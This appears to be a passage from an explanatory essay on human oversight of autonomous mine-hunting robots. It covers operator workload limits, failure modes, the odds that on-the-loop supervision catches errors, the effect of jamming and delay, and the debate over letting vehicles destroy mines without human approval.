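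Attention falls during a long watch. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), Mackworth asked 25 observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. This task was duller than mine hunting, but it resembles supervising a robot as it crosses empty sand.

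Workload limits how many vehicles one person can supervise. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance fell significantly at 16, and the results suggested that operators start to struggle when they are busy more than about 70% of the time.

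For a team of search robots, that threshold gives a rough limit of

N = 0.7T / (c · s)

where T is the length of the mission, c is the number of contacts from each vehicle and s is the time a person needs for each contact. If every vehicle sends 34 contacts in 90 minutes and each takes a minute to review, N is 1.9, so one person can handle only one vehicle. At 20 seconds per contact, the limit is five. The real number would be lower if contacts arrived in bursts, and the formula leaves no time for a vehicle that gets stuck.

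### The decisions people can keep

Before launch, when no link is needed, people choose the area, the time limit, the largest acceptable position error and the threshold at which the software marks an object. The threshold also determines the reviewer's workload. The lower setting described earlier would produce about 85 contacts in the illustrative lane. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 85 of the 90 minutes that the Marine Corps allowed for clearing the lane.

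People can review the contacts and approve each neutralisation during or after the search. Someone must then decide whether to declare the lane safe. The directive governs only the use of force, so it does not regulate this decision, even though a landing force depends on the decision more than on any single neutralisation.

| Failure | Decision that could catch it | Information the person needs |
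|---|---|---|
| Missed mine | Choosing the threshold; declaring the lane safe | Detection rate for similar mines, including buried ones, on a similar seabed; raw data; results from another kind of sensor |
| False alarm | Reviewing contacts | Sonar image with its surroundings; a view from another angle or a camera image |
| Wrong position | Setting the position error limit; declaring the lane safe | Last trusted fix; estimated error since then; a check against a surveyed marker |
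| Wrong object reacquired | Approving neutralisation | Images from both visits; positions of neighbouring objects |
| Lost link | Setting the vehicle's instructions before launch; declaring the lane safe | Time and position of the last message; the recovered log and raw data |

A missed mine is the hardest failure to catch. The person declaring the lane safe can only estimate how many mines the search probably missed and decide whether that risk is acceptable. If nobody has tested the system in similar surf, that estimate is a guess, and it may be wiser to search again with a different sensor or choose another beach.

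False alarms are easier for a reviewer to catch because each comes with an image. A wrong position can go unnoticed because a clear image of a mine gives the reviewer no reason to doubt the coordinates beside it. The reviewer therefore needs the history of the navigation estimate as well as the image.

### The limits of supervision on the loop

A supervisor prevents a wrong action only if the error is visible, the link is working and the supervisor notices in time. If these have independent probabilities v, u and a, the chance of stopping the action is

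v · u · a

If a robot's impending destruction of the wrong object is visible to the supervisor in 90% of cases, the link works 80% of the time, and the supervisor notices 75% of visible errors in time, the chance of stopping the robot is 54%. A supervisor who sees only the contacts marked by the software has no chance of catching a mine it failed to mark. When jamming breaks the link, the supervisor cannot correct any error. More training or a better screen cannot help in either case, because they improve only the chance that the supervisor notices a visible error in time.

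Delay can have the same effect as a broken link. If a vehicle needs 80 seconds to send a sonar image and fires 60 seconds after it starts sending, the supervisor sees the object only after the explosion.

The vehicle could wait longer, but in a design with a human on the loop it proceeds unless the supervisor objects, so an enemy who jams the link can keep the supervisor from stopping it.

### The dispute over autonomy

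Supporters of greater autonomy argue that it keeps people out of danger and continues to work when links fail. A robot that needs approval can do nothing about a mine while an enemy jams its link, and the commander may have to send divers or delay the landing. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, gives speed as another reason for greater autonomy. It describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor, and suggests that the US military may need fully autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

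An unarmed crawler can search alone and a remotely operated vehicle can place the charge, so divers can get much of the benefit without a machine deciding to fire. The case for autonomous neutralisation is therefore strongest when the communications link is down and there is no time to wait for it to return.

Supporters of human approval argue that a person can catch errors that software cannot detect. A network trained to separate mines from clutter may give a high score to a diver's equipment or a friendly navigation beacon, because it has no category for either. A person may recognise the object, or know that a friendly team is working nearby. This argument depends on the person having information that the software lacks, because someone who sees only the same blurred image and a score of 0.9 may just agree with the software.

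Human approval can also leave mines in place. Suppose a vehicle revisits the 34 contacts in the illustrative lane, correctly recognises all nine marked mines and mistakes 5% of the 25 harmless objects for mines. Acting alone, it would blow up an average of 1.25 harmless objects. A reviewer who rejected 80% of the mistakes but also 10% of the mines would reduce that average to 0.25, but would leave an average of 0.9 mines in place. A surviving mine is much worse than a wrong explosion on an empty beach just before a landing, but a wrong explosion could be worse in a harbour with civilian divers.

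The place and the people nearby should therefore influence how much the vehicle may do on its own. Where people may be in the water, it should not detonate anything if it loses its communications link. On a closed beach under fire, a commander could approve specific contacts before launch and let the vehicle destroy them without a link, provided that it can match each object to its earlier image. The vehicle would leave any new object alone and record its position. A reviewer can also reject an object for destruction without declaring it harmless, and landing craft can steer around it if there is room.
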